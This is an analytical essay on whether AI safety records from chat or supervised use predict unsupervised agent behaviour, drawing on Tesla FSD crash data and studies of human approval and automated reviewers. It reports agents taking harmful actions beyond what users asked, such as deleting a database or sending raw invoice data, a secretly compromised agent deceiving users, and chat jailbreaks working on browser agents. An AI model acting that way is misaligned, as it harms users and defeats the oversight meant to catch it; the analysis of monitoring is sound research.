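At least some safe behaviour learned in chat probably carries over to agent use, because the model has the same weights in both. Rodríguez and colleagues found a pattern in chat that still identified harmful requests when the models had tools. Gupta and colleagues found that requests their models refused in chat were less likely to end in an unsafe tool call.

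The two versions of Qwen3.8-27B in the table above also suggest that refusals in chat are related to behaviour as an agent. The "uncensored" version blocked far fewer unauthorised actions than the original and completed far more authorised tasks. Developers usually make such versions by weakening a model's refusals, which may explain both differences. This is only weak evidence, because Yang and colleagues don't describe how the uncensored version was made.

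Weaknesses found in chat may carry over to agents more reliably than strengths. Kumar, Lau and colleagues found that methods for getting around refusals in chat also worked on browser agents. If a trick works on a model in chat, a developer should probably assume that it also works on an agent built on that model. Refusals in chat are much weaker evidence that the agent will refuse.

How well safe chat behaviour carries over to tool use also seems to depend on whether the harm is in the model's written answer or in its tool call. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, the tools only helped the model look at an image, and the harm was still in the written answer. The models ranked almost the same on safety with and without tools, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, the harm was in the tool call, and the rank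 correlation between chat and action was only about 0.24. The studies used different models, and eight models with similar chat scores can't give a precise estimate. Still, a company could learn a lot from models' chat records when choosing one for an agent that answers questions, but much less when choosing one to make payments.

Safe behaviour may carry over from chat to tool use better in newer models, because developers increasingly train them on tasks with tools. Their safe behaviour as agents would then come partly from that training, so a developer could not attribute it to chat training alone.

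### Whether the gap has narrowed

Giving the leading models tools now seems to make them only slightly more likely to produce harmful answers. Takehi and colleagues found that tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Among open-weight models, the increase ranged from 2.7 to 12.6 points. GPT-4o's increase in BrowserART was 62 points, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the test included harmful actions as well as harmful text.

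The best recent agents do well on harmful-action tests that have no chat version. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pursued permitted and prohibited goals over conversations that averaged 14.7 turns, changing tactics as the agent responded. The rate of unsafe completions fell from 47% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22% for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also completed 94% of the legitimate tasks. That combination of safety and task completion is better than AGENTBOUNDARY would suggest for GPT-5.5, though both the tests and the models differ.

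Newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 had an unsafe completion rate of 58%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 41%, while the older Llama-3.3-70B had 7%. Asif and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

Comparisons between tests are especially unreliable. GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 74% of BrowserART tasks, 66% of the tasks in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test where the agent faced a danger, and 22% of BLINDSPOT cases. Because one model's rate can vary this much between tests, a lower rate on a 2026 test than on a different 2024 test doesn't by itself show progress. The trend within BLINDSPOT is better evidence, because every model faced the same kinds of attack.

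Anthropic tests chat and agents separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful chat requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at about the same rate. Someone who predicted its behaviour as an agent from the chat results would have wrongly expected a decline.

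The leading models have therefore probably become much better at refusing harmful actions since 2024, but it is unclear how large a gap remains between their behaviour with tools and in chat. The 2026 experiments that compared chat with harmful tool calls often still found a large gap, but they used open-weight models, many of them small.

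## Supervised driving miles as evidence for driverless cars

A chat assistant's safety record reflects both the model and the people who read its replies and stop its mistakes. The record of a supervised car likewise reflects both the software and the driver. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with software that steers the car while they watch, and the company now runs some taxis with nobody at the wheel. The possible harms are the same with and without a driver, so cars make it easier to see how much of a safety record is due to the driver.

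### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The SAE J3016 standard defines levels of automated driving. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must always watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city, and must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis.

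Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company prepared for European regulators, stresses that the levels describe who is responsible for what, not how capable the software is. It attributes FSD's low collision rates to a combination of factors, including drivers who can take over and a system that monitors their attention. Tesla writes that FSD's safety "is not contingent on flawless performance". The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the car and its driver.

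### The catch-rate relation

Let $e$ be the number of dangerous errors the software makes per mile, meaning errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let $c$ be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the driver stops. Over $N$ miles, the software makes $eN$ dangerous errors. The driver stops $ceN$ of them, and the other $(1-c)eN$ end in crashes. Dividing by $N$ gives the crash rate $r$ that the carmaker observes:

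$$r = e\,(1-c)$$

The rate of dangerous errors is then $e = r/(1-c)$. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, which would imply the following:

| Catch rate | Miles between dangerous errors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,300,000 |
| 90% | 530,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,300 |

For a given observed crash rate, the larger the share of the software's errors that the drivers caught, the more errors the software must have made.

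Tesla estimates that the average US driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles. If the drivers supervising FSD caught 87.5% of its dangerous errors, the software would have major collisions at the same rate without them. If they caught 99%, its rate would be about 12 times the average driver's.

Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers catch the system's errors. It does report that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after the monitoring system warned the driver. That suggests most drivers were watching the road, but an attentive driver can still react too late.

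The crash rate can also hide changes in the software. If an update halves the number of dangerous errors, but drivers relax and catch 98% of them instead of 99%, the crash rate stays the same even though the software would be twice as safe without a driver.

The formula leaves out some crashes and oversimplifies others. Drivers cause crashes themselves, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was doing fine. Other people hit cars that are doing nothing wrong. And some errors end harmlessly even if nobody reacts, because the road happens to be empty or another driver brakes. A fuller version is

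$$r = e\,h\,(1-c) + d + b$$

where $e$ now counts every hazardous error, $h$ is the chance that an uncaught one ends in a crash, $d$ is the rate of crashes the supervising driver causes, and $b$ is the rate of crashes other people cause. These terms can matter a lot. If half of FSD's major collisions were other people's doing, a 99% catch rate would imply a crash-causing error every 106,000 miles instead of every 53,000.

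Drivers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes ten sudden errors and 1,000 slow ones in 10 million miles, and that drivers catch half of the sudden errors and 99.9% of the slow ones. Sudden errors would then cause five crashes and slow errors one. An engineer working from those crashes would concentrate on sudden errors, but without a driver the slow ones would cause 99% of the crashes.

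### How Tesla has used its record

In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to make unsupervised driving safe, up from the 6 billion he had previously suggested. The fleet passed 10 billion in May, and according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, it was adding about 29 million miles a day by late April.

Musk's threshold concerned data for developing the software, and a fleet that size does encounter many rare situations. Ten billion miles is also more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate precisely, but these miles measure the safety of supervised cars. Another 10 billion supervised miles would give a more precise estimate of $r$ but would not separate $e$ from $c$.

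Tesla also used the record to seek approval for FSD in Europe. In 2025, North American cars with its latest hardware drove almost 2 billion miles on FSD. Tesla reports that these cars had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile on FSD, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Its engineers also drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the software. Zero such collisions over that distance is still compatible with a true rate of one per 264,000 miles, and the engineers were supervising the cars.

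The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026. By late July, Tesla had data on 65.7 million kilometres in five EU countries, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据*, 2026). There were no major collisions on motorways and six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on other roads. Tesla says this makes FSD 2.8 times as safe as manual driving on those other roads. With only six collisions, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6.

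The regulators were approving a product that includes a driver, so a record of car and driver together is the right kind of evidence for their decision. But the catch rate may differ in Europe, because Tesla's figures on attention during lane changes came from the North American version of its driver monitoring, and European drivers face different roads.

### Disputes over the comparison with human drivers

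newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026) describes how the news agency asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to examine the statistics Tesla had shown European regulators. Ten called them misleading marketing. A Swedish official told reporters that regulators consider all the evidence and don't rely on headline figures, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's '7 Times Safer' FSD Claim Under Fire*. France declined to approve the system, citing safety.

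Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, had already raised many of the objections in *New Tesla FSD safety data* when Tesla published an earlier version of the figures in November 2025.

His first objection is that the average US car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have, so almost any new car would do better. A fairer baseline is a modern Tesla with a person driving. Using that baseline cuts FSD's advantage in the November 2025 highway figures from about six times to 1.8 times. Tesla agrees that comparing cars within its own fleet is the most direct method, and says the comparison with the US average only reinforces the result. By July 2026, it was reporting 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a ratio of 2.5. At that ratio, the software alone would be worse than a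 human driver if the people supervising FSD caught more than 60% of its dangerous errors.

The two sides also disagree about which crashes to count. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Its US average comes from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing, including many with no airbag deployment. Koopman argues that this mismatch makes Tesla's crashes look rarer. Landes reports in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that Reuters found the mismatch inflated FSD's advantage roughly threefold. Tesla replies that no federal data is a closer match, since about 72% of the crashes in the main alternative involved only property damage. It adds that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. That is true, but crashes that need a tow truck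 probably go unreported less often.

Tesla may also miss some of FSD's crashes. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, which it says gives drivers time to recognise a hazard and take over. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashed eight seconds later, Tesla would count it as a manual crash. Senator Markey's office, in a letter to the US road safety regulator, pointed out that Tesla gets no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications. This also happens with manually driven Teslas, so the missing data should distort comparisons within the fleet less than comparisons with the US average.

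FSD's larger share of highway driving accounts for only a small part of its claimed safety advantage. Highways made up 63% of FSD's miles and 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles on other roads. At those rates, moving from 46% to 63% highway driving would lower the crash rate by about 16%. Tesla also compares crash rates separately for each type of road.

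But drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may choose the easier miles on every type of road. Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest moments to the driver. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and says its results show associations rather than cause and effect. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

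Even if Tesla were right on every one of these points, its figures would still describe supervised driving.

### What happened when Tesla removed the monitors

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and has since extended the driverless service to other cities in Texas. The first row of this table comes from Electrek. The second comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, which used federal crash reports. The last column gives the 95% range, assuming crashes happen independently at a constant rate.

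| Period | Crashes | Miles (approximate) | Miles per crash | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

Tesla's cars had a monitor aboard for every mile driven over the period of the first 14 crashes, according to an Electrek article quoted by DSHR (2026) in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service*. Some news coverage nevertheless described those crashes as the record of a driverless fleet. The mileage is an estimate, extrapolated from a figure of 700,000 miles through November. Tesla later reported five more crashes with monitors aboard, but they can't go into the table without a matching mileage.

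The crash rate did not clearly rise when the monitors left, although the catch-rate relation might lead us to expect a rise. The monitors may have caught few errors, since a person in the passenger seat can stop the car but can't steer it. The software may also have caused few of the crashes. After Tesla released its previously confidential crash descriptions in May 2026, Electrek (2026), often a critic of the company, concluded that in most of the crashes an inattentive human driver rear-ended or sideswiped the robotaxi. A monitor could not have prevented many of those. Tesla may also have improved the software between the two periods.

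These crash rates can't be compared with FSD's 5.3 million miles per major collision, because the federal reports include very minor contacts. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) mentions a contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Electrek's estimate that the monitored fleet crashed about four times as often as human drivers probably overstates the difference for the same reason. Some crashes were more serious, though, including a driverless one that put someone in hospital.

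Motorhead says driverless crashes surged in late summer, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla was expanding the service quickly. On 22 July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The nine crashes up to the end of July therefore happened over perhaps 450,000 miles, and the 15 in August and September over about 1.5 million. Crashes per mile roughly halved, but the counts are too small to be sure the service became safer.

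Two million driverless miles are enough to rule out some of the worst possibilities. If drivers caught 99% of the dangerous errors in customers' cars, and the robotaxis made such errors just as often, the driverless fleet should have had about 38 major collisions. It reported only 24 crashes of any kind, so either drivers catch well under 99% of FSD's dangerous errors or the robotaxis make fewer of them. The robotaxis may well make fewer, because they use a modified version of the software, work in areas Tesla has selected and have remote operators to help them.

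The same two million miles are too few to show that the robotaxis are as safe as Tesla says supervised cars are. At the supervised rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, cars would usually drive that far without one. Even with no major collisions, the 95% upper limit on the robotaxis' rate would be one per 667,000 miles, about the same as Tesla's figure for the average US driver.

Remote operators also still drove the cars at times after the monitor was removed. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since the driverless service began, in which a remote operator was driving. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took control. The crash reports cover only collisions, so Loynds's observation that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision does not show how often takeovers fail. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many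 went well.

### Takeovers and simulated crashes

Records of takeovers can supply the information that crash counts lack. If drivers take over $t$ times per mile, and a share $q$ of those takeovers prevents a crash, then they catch $tq$ dangerous errors per mile. Adding the crashes that still happened, and treating those as uncaught errors, gives

$$e = r + tq \qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{tq}{r+tq}$$

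Tesla has never published how far its cars drive between takeovers, and Electrek criticizes it for this in *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*. The best public substitute is a website where owners log their drives. With version 14 of FSD, they recorded one critical takeover per 1,996 miles overall and one per 869 miles in cities. A critical takeover is one the owner judged necessary to avoid a serious incident. These figures come from about 344,000 miles driven by volunteers, who may differ from other owners in how they drive and how readily they take over.

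Combining the overall figure with Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision gives very different answers, depending on how many critical takeovers really prevented one:

| Takeovers that prevented a major collision | Catch rate | Miles between dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.96% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.6% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 96.4% | 192,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 1.45 million |

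A commentary quoted in the comments on DSHR's post counted every critical takeover as a crash and concluded that FSD crashes 187 times as often as a human driver. That figure is almost certainly too high, because a cautious driver takes over long before a crash is certain. In the last row of the table, the software alone would be more than twice as safe as Tesla's average US driver. The public data don't show which row is closest to the truth.

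Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on FSD, has said that before FSD can drive unsupervised, it must go as far between critical interventions as human drivers go between collisions, about 700,000 miles. This test is demanding because it counts every critical intervention as a prevented collision. Passing it would be strong evidence of safety, provided drivers intervened whenever they should have. By the volunteers' figures, FSD went about 1/350 of the required distance between critical interventions.

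Errors that drivers don't correct and that don't cause a crash can also be informative. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents among about 2.9 million cars equipped with the system. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, since most drivers presumably never report such mistakes, but they show faults that a driverless car would have to avoid.

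Engineers can estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash by simulating what would have happened without them. They start from the car's sensor recordings, replace the driver's action with what the software would have done, and model how nearby people and vehicles would have responded. Waymo did this for its early operations in Phoenix, Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, many of them minor, and the simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over.

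The operators therefore seem to have prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%. The cars actually had one contact per 339,000 miles, while the software alone would have had an estimated one per 130,000. These figures depend on the simulated road users behaving realistically, and a pedestrian who would have jumped out of the way in real life may not do so in a simulation. Some of the 18 actual contacts were other drivers' fault, so the operators probably caught more than 62% of the software's own errors. Still, this kind of estimate is far more useful than a crash count for deciding whether to remove the driver.

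### Waymo's staged removal of its drivers

Waymo removed its operators gradually. Only 65,000 of the 6.1 million miles in Phoenix were driven with nobody at the wheel. That was far too few to measure safety directly, because even a perfect record over that distance would be compatible with a crash every 22,000 miles. At first, the company had to rely mainly on its supervised miles and simulations. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 and later expanded to other cities.

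Driverless miles in a small area test the forecast from the simulations while limiting the damage if it was wrong. If crashes are more frequent than forecast, the company can put the operators back. Each expansion brings new roads and weather, so a forecast for one city may not hold in the next. Tesla has also removed people in stages, moving the supervisor to the passenger seat before sending out cars with nobody aboard, but it hasn't published a comparable analysis of takeovers.

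By spring 2026, Waymo had 127 million driverless miles. It reported 82% fewer airbag deployments and 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to Electrek. These are the company's own figures, and like Tesla's, they depend on the choice of benchmark, although Koopman considers Waymo's benchmark much more careful. Waymo's remote staff can advise a car, but they don't steer it. Whichever benchmark is right, these miles are therefore direct evidence about the driverless service, and nobody has to guess how many of the car's mistakes a human supervisor caught.

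### How far supervised miles can go

A bad supervised record is better evidence than a good one. Drivers either catch the software's errors or miss them, so removing the drivers can't reduce crashes unless they were causing some themselves. A supervised car that has too many crashes that start with its own errors therefore isn't ready to drive alone, but if it has very few, the reason could be either the software or the drivers.

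Supervised miles are also the safest way to discover rare situations and test updates, and they can show whether the supervised product is worth having. Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles would be much more informative about a driverless car if they came with a count of takeovers and an estimate of how many prevented a crash, broken down by road type and software version. Tesla appears to have much of this data. In 2024, it published updates claiming improvements such as a fourfold increase in the distance between takeovers, but it never gave the distance itself.

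## What human approval does to an agent's safety record

Waymo's trained operators prevented an estimated 62% of the contacts their cars would otherwise have had. People who approve an AI agent's actions may catch a far smaller share of its errors. In one experiment, 1,053 testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If real users do no better, a supervised agent's safety record is close to what it would have been without supervision.

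### From reading an answer to reviewing finished work

A person can check a model's work at four points, and later checks are generally weaker. A reader checks a chat answer before anything has happened, and a bad answer usually does no harm unless the reader acts on it.

An agent that asks for approval also waits for a person, but the person only has to click, and the request usually covers a single step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what happened several steps earlier.

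Someone who lets an agent run and interrupts it when something goes wrong has to watch it and react quickly. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards helps only if someone can undo the damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where a report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harms were partly or wholly permanent, so even a perfect review could have fully reversed only about 60% of them. The true share of reversible harms may be higher, since people are probably more likely to report a loss they can't fix.

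Most users combine these checks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners described setting limits in advance, following the agent as it worked and reviewing the result. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The same person's catch rate can therefore vary from one task to the next.

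In Anthropic's autonomy study, experienced users of Claude Code relied less on approval and more on interruption, interrupting in about 9% of turns. Many interruptions were unrelated to danger. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they inform or correct Claude in about 3% of turns. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions these interruptions prevent.

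The same study found less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Its involvement figures don't measure how often people catch errors, since a person can be involved in every step and still miss them.

### The approval experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

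The testers stopped 143 of the commands. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts they see constantly. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on.

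Anthropic makes the product that won this comparison and published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would have mattered little to them. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than the request to send report.csv. The catch rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

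The figure for auto mode also depends on the test. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate on tasks designed to leave the permitted scope unclear.

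Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since the 3% they refuse could be exactly the dangerous ones. Users reject a much larger share, 39%, of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to look harder at some requests than others. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If approval catches 13.6% of dangerous actions in the other sessions and none in these, it catches about 10% on average across all sessions.

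### Independent studies of approval

Independent researchers have measured higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to confirm a flight only 12%. Some approvals of the call were arguably not mistakes, since many travellers would be happy for an agent to make it.

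Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, participants stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. With a display that quoted the user's original instruction and linked earlier steps to the pending action, they stopped 76%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since participants who saw the same facts as a plain chronological log stopped 67.5%. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance. The display with linked steps increased the time per decision from 16 to 33 seconds.

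These catch rates are higher than Anthropic's, probably because bad actions were so common. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session of otherwise harmless ones. Dangerous commands are presumably even rarer in real coding work, so Anthropic's 13.6% seems a better guide to routine approvals than 45% or 60%.

Prompting people less often might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can be less safe than sending fewer. For example, if a tool asked about every action and its users' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, they would stop 5% of dangerous actions. If it asked only about the riskiest actions, which included 60% of the dangerous ones, and the catch rate stayed at 17%, they would stop about 10%.

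Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts aren't enough, though. Another group of participants wrote standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and their own rules determined which actions they saw.

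Catch rates may also decline over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who mostly watch a system lose the skills and awareness needed to correct it.

### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real Claude Code use in May and June 2026. The sample included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

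These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, each mode would have 63 seriously harmful sessions and neither would be safer. Users also choose their mode, and may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

In the experiment, the testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, a ratio of nearly 8. The flagged sessions differ between the modes by a factor of only 2.6. The way Anthropic selected the sessions could explain the smaller gap. Real users may also guard their own projects better than the testers guarded a test environment.

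### Why weak supervision makes a record easier to transfer

By the catch-rate relation from the previous section, removing a check that stops a share $c$ of dangerous errors multiplies the harm rate by

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

At 13.6%, this is 1/0.864, or about 1.16. An agent that caused 100 harms with such an approver would cause about 116 without one.

| Check | Share stopped | Harm rate without the check |
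|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.05 times as high |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 1.8 times |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 2.5 times |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked display | 76% | 4.1 times |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 89% | 9.1 times |

A safety record is therefore more useful for predicting how an agent would behave without supervision if its supervisor was weak. The developer doesn't need to know the catch rate precisely. If a weak supervisor catches between 5% and 17% of harmful actions, removing the supervisor multiplies harm by between 1.05 and 1.20. For a careful supervisor who catches between 90% and 99%, the multiplier could be between 10 and 100.

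When a supervisor catches few errors, the harm rate also closely follows changes in the model. If an update halves an agent's dangerous errors and its users respond by paying no attention at all, their catch rate falls from 13.6% to zero, but harm still falls by 42%. With attentive drivers, a small lapse in attention could cancel out the same improvement.

Weak supervision still leaves users exposed to nearly all of the agent's errors. The 1.16 figure applies only to harms that people catch at the average rate, and in Yan's study the catch rate ranged from 12% to 79% depending on the action. If users reliably stop the most destructive commands and approve the rest, the agent's record will look safest for the harms that would increase most without user approval.

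An agent that works entirely alone also loses two other human checks, interruption and later review. If those prevented half of the harm that got past approval (an invented figure), removing all three checks would multiply harm by 2.3. People may also give an agent more work once it stops asking for permission. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If removing approval increased work by a similar amount, a harm rate 1.16 times as high would mean about 45% more total harm.

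Many Claude Code users no longer approve each action. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. If auto mode really stops 89% of dangerous actions, a safety record gathered with it is a much weaker guide to how the agent would behave without it than the old manual record was. But software can log everything it blocks. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. A developer who sorted the real dangers from the false alarms in such a log could estimate the agent's own error rate, which is much harder to do from inattentive users' clicks.

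### The reader of a chat answer

If people reading chat answers catch a much larger share of errors than people approving an agent's actions, most of the protection from human review disappears when a model first gets tools. For example, if chat readers stop 90% of dangerous errors and approvers stop 13.6%, moving the same work from chat to an agent with approval prompts would multiply harm by 8.6. Removing the prompts afterwards would multiply it by only another 1.16.

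Chat users are probably better at catching problems than people who supervise agents. A chat user asked for the answer, usually has only one to consider, and must choose to act on it before it can cause damage. An agent's supervisor gets a stream of requests they didn't ask for, and each one delays the work they want finished.

However, *Are You Sure?* gives some evidence that readers are a weak check too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants or preparing a medical report, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd after seeing an ordinary disclaimer, and 25% did when an alert interrupted their work. Technical experts did no better than other participants. Many of the tasks involved reading the agent's output and relying on it, much as people do in chat. The deceptions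 were deliberate, though, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice.

If chat readers caught only 8.6% of dangerous errors, users would lose no human protection by moving to an agent with approval prompts. The plausible effect of that move therefore ranges from almost nothing to a severalfold increase in harm. Developers could narrow the range by repeating Anthropic's experiment in chat, planting a dangerous command in one answer and counting how many people run it in a sealed test environment.

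## Reweighting a safety record for a different kind of use

People use agents and chat assistants for different mixes of tasks. A developer that has sorted its chat safety record by kind of task can correct for this by recomputing the overall harm rate with the agents' mix, a method statisticians call reweighting. Demographers have for about a century used the same calculation, which they call standardisation, to compare death rates between countries with young and old populations, for example.

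### The calculation

The developer first divides use into strata, which are groups of similar sessions. For each stratum $x$, it estimates the harm rate per session, $r(x)$, from the old data. It then averages these rates, using each stratum's share of the new use, $p_\text{new}(x)$:

$$R_\text{new}=\sum_x r(x)\,p_\text{new}(x)$$

The developer can get the same answer by giving each old session a weight:

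$$w(x)=\frac{p_\text{new}(x)}{p_\text{old}(x)}$$

The new rate is then the total weight of the harmful sessions divided by the total number of sessions. If a kind of task makes up 5% of the old use and 50% of the new use, each harmful session of that kind counts ten times.

Large weights make the estimate less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few sessions. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision:

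$$n_\text{eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The sums run over individual sessions. If every session has the same weight, the effective sample size equals the actual one.

### An example with four kinds of session

Suppose a company has recorded a million sessions with a product that mostly answers questions but can also run commands for some users. The company now plans an agent that will mostly run commands. The figures in this example are invented.

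| Kind of session | Old sessions | Harms | Harms per 100,000 | New share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500,000 | 10 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Drafting | 300,000 | 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Code advice | 150,000 | 15 | 10 | 30% | 2 |
| Running commands | 50,000 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 10 |

The old harm rate was 5.8 per 100,000 sessions. With the new shares, it is 33.3, nearly six times as high. Reweighting cuts the company's effective sample size by more than four fifths, to about 177,000, but the estimate is still usable. Its 95% range is about 23 to 46 per 100,000, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 30 harms in the sessions that ran commands.

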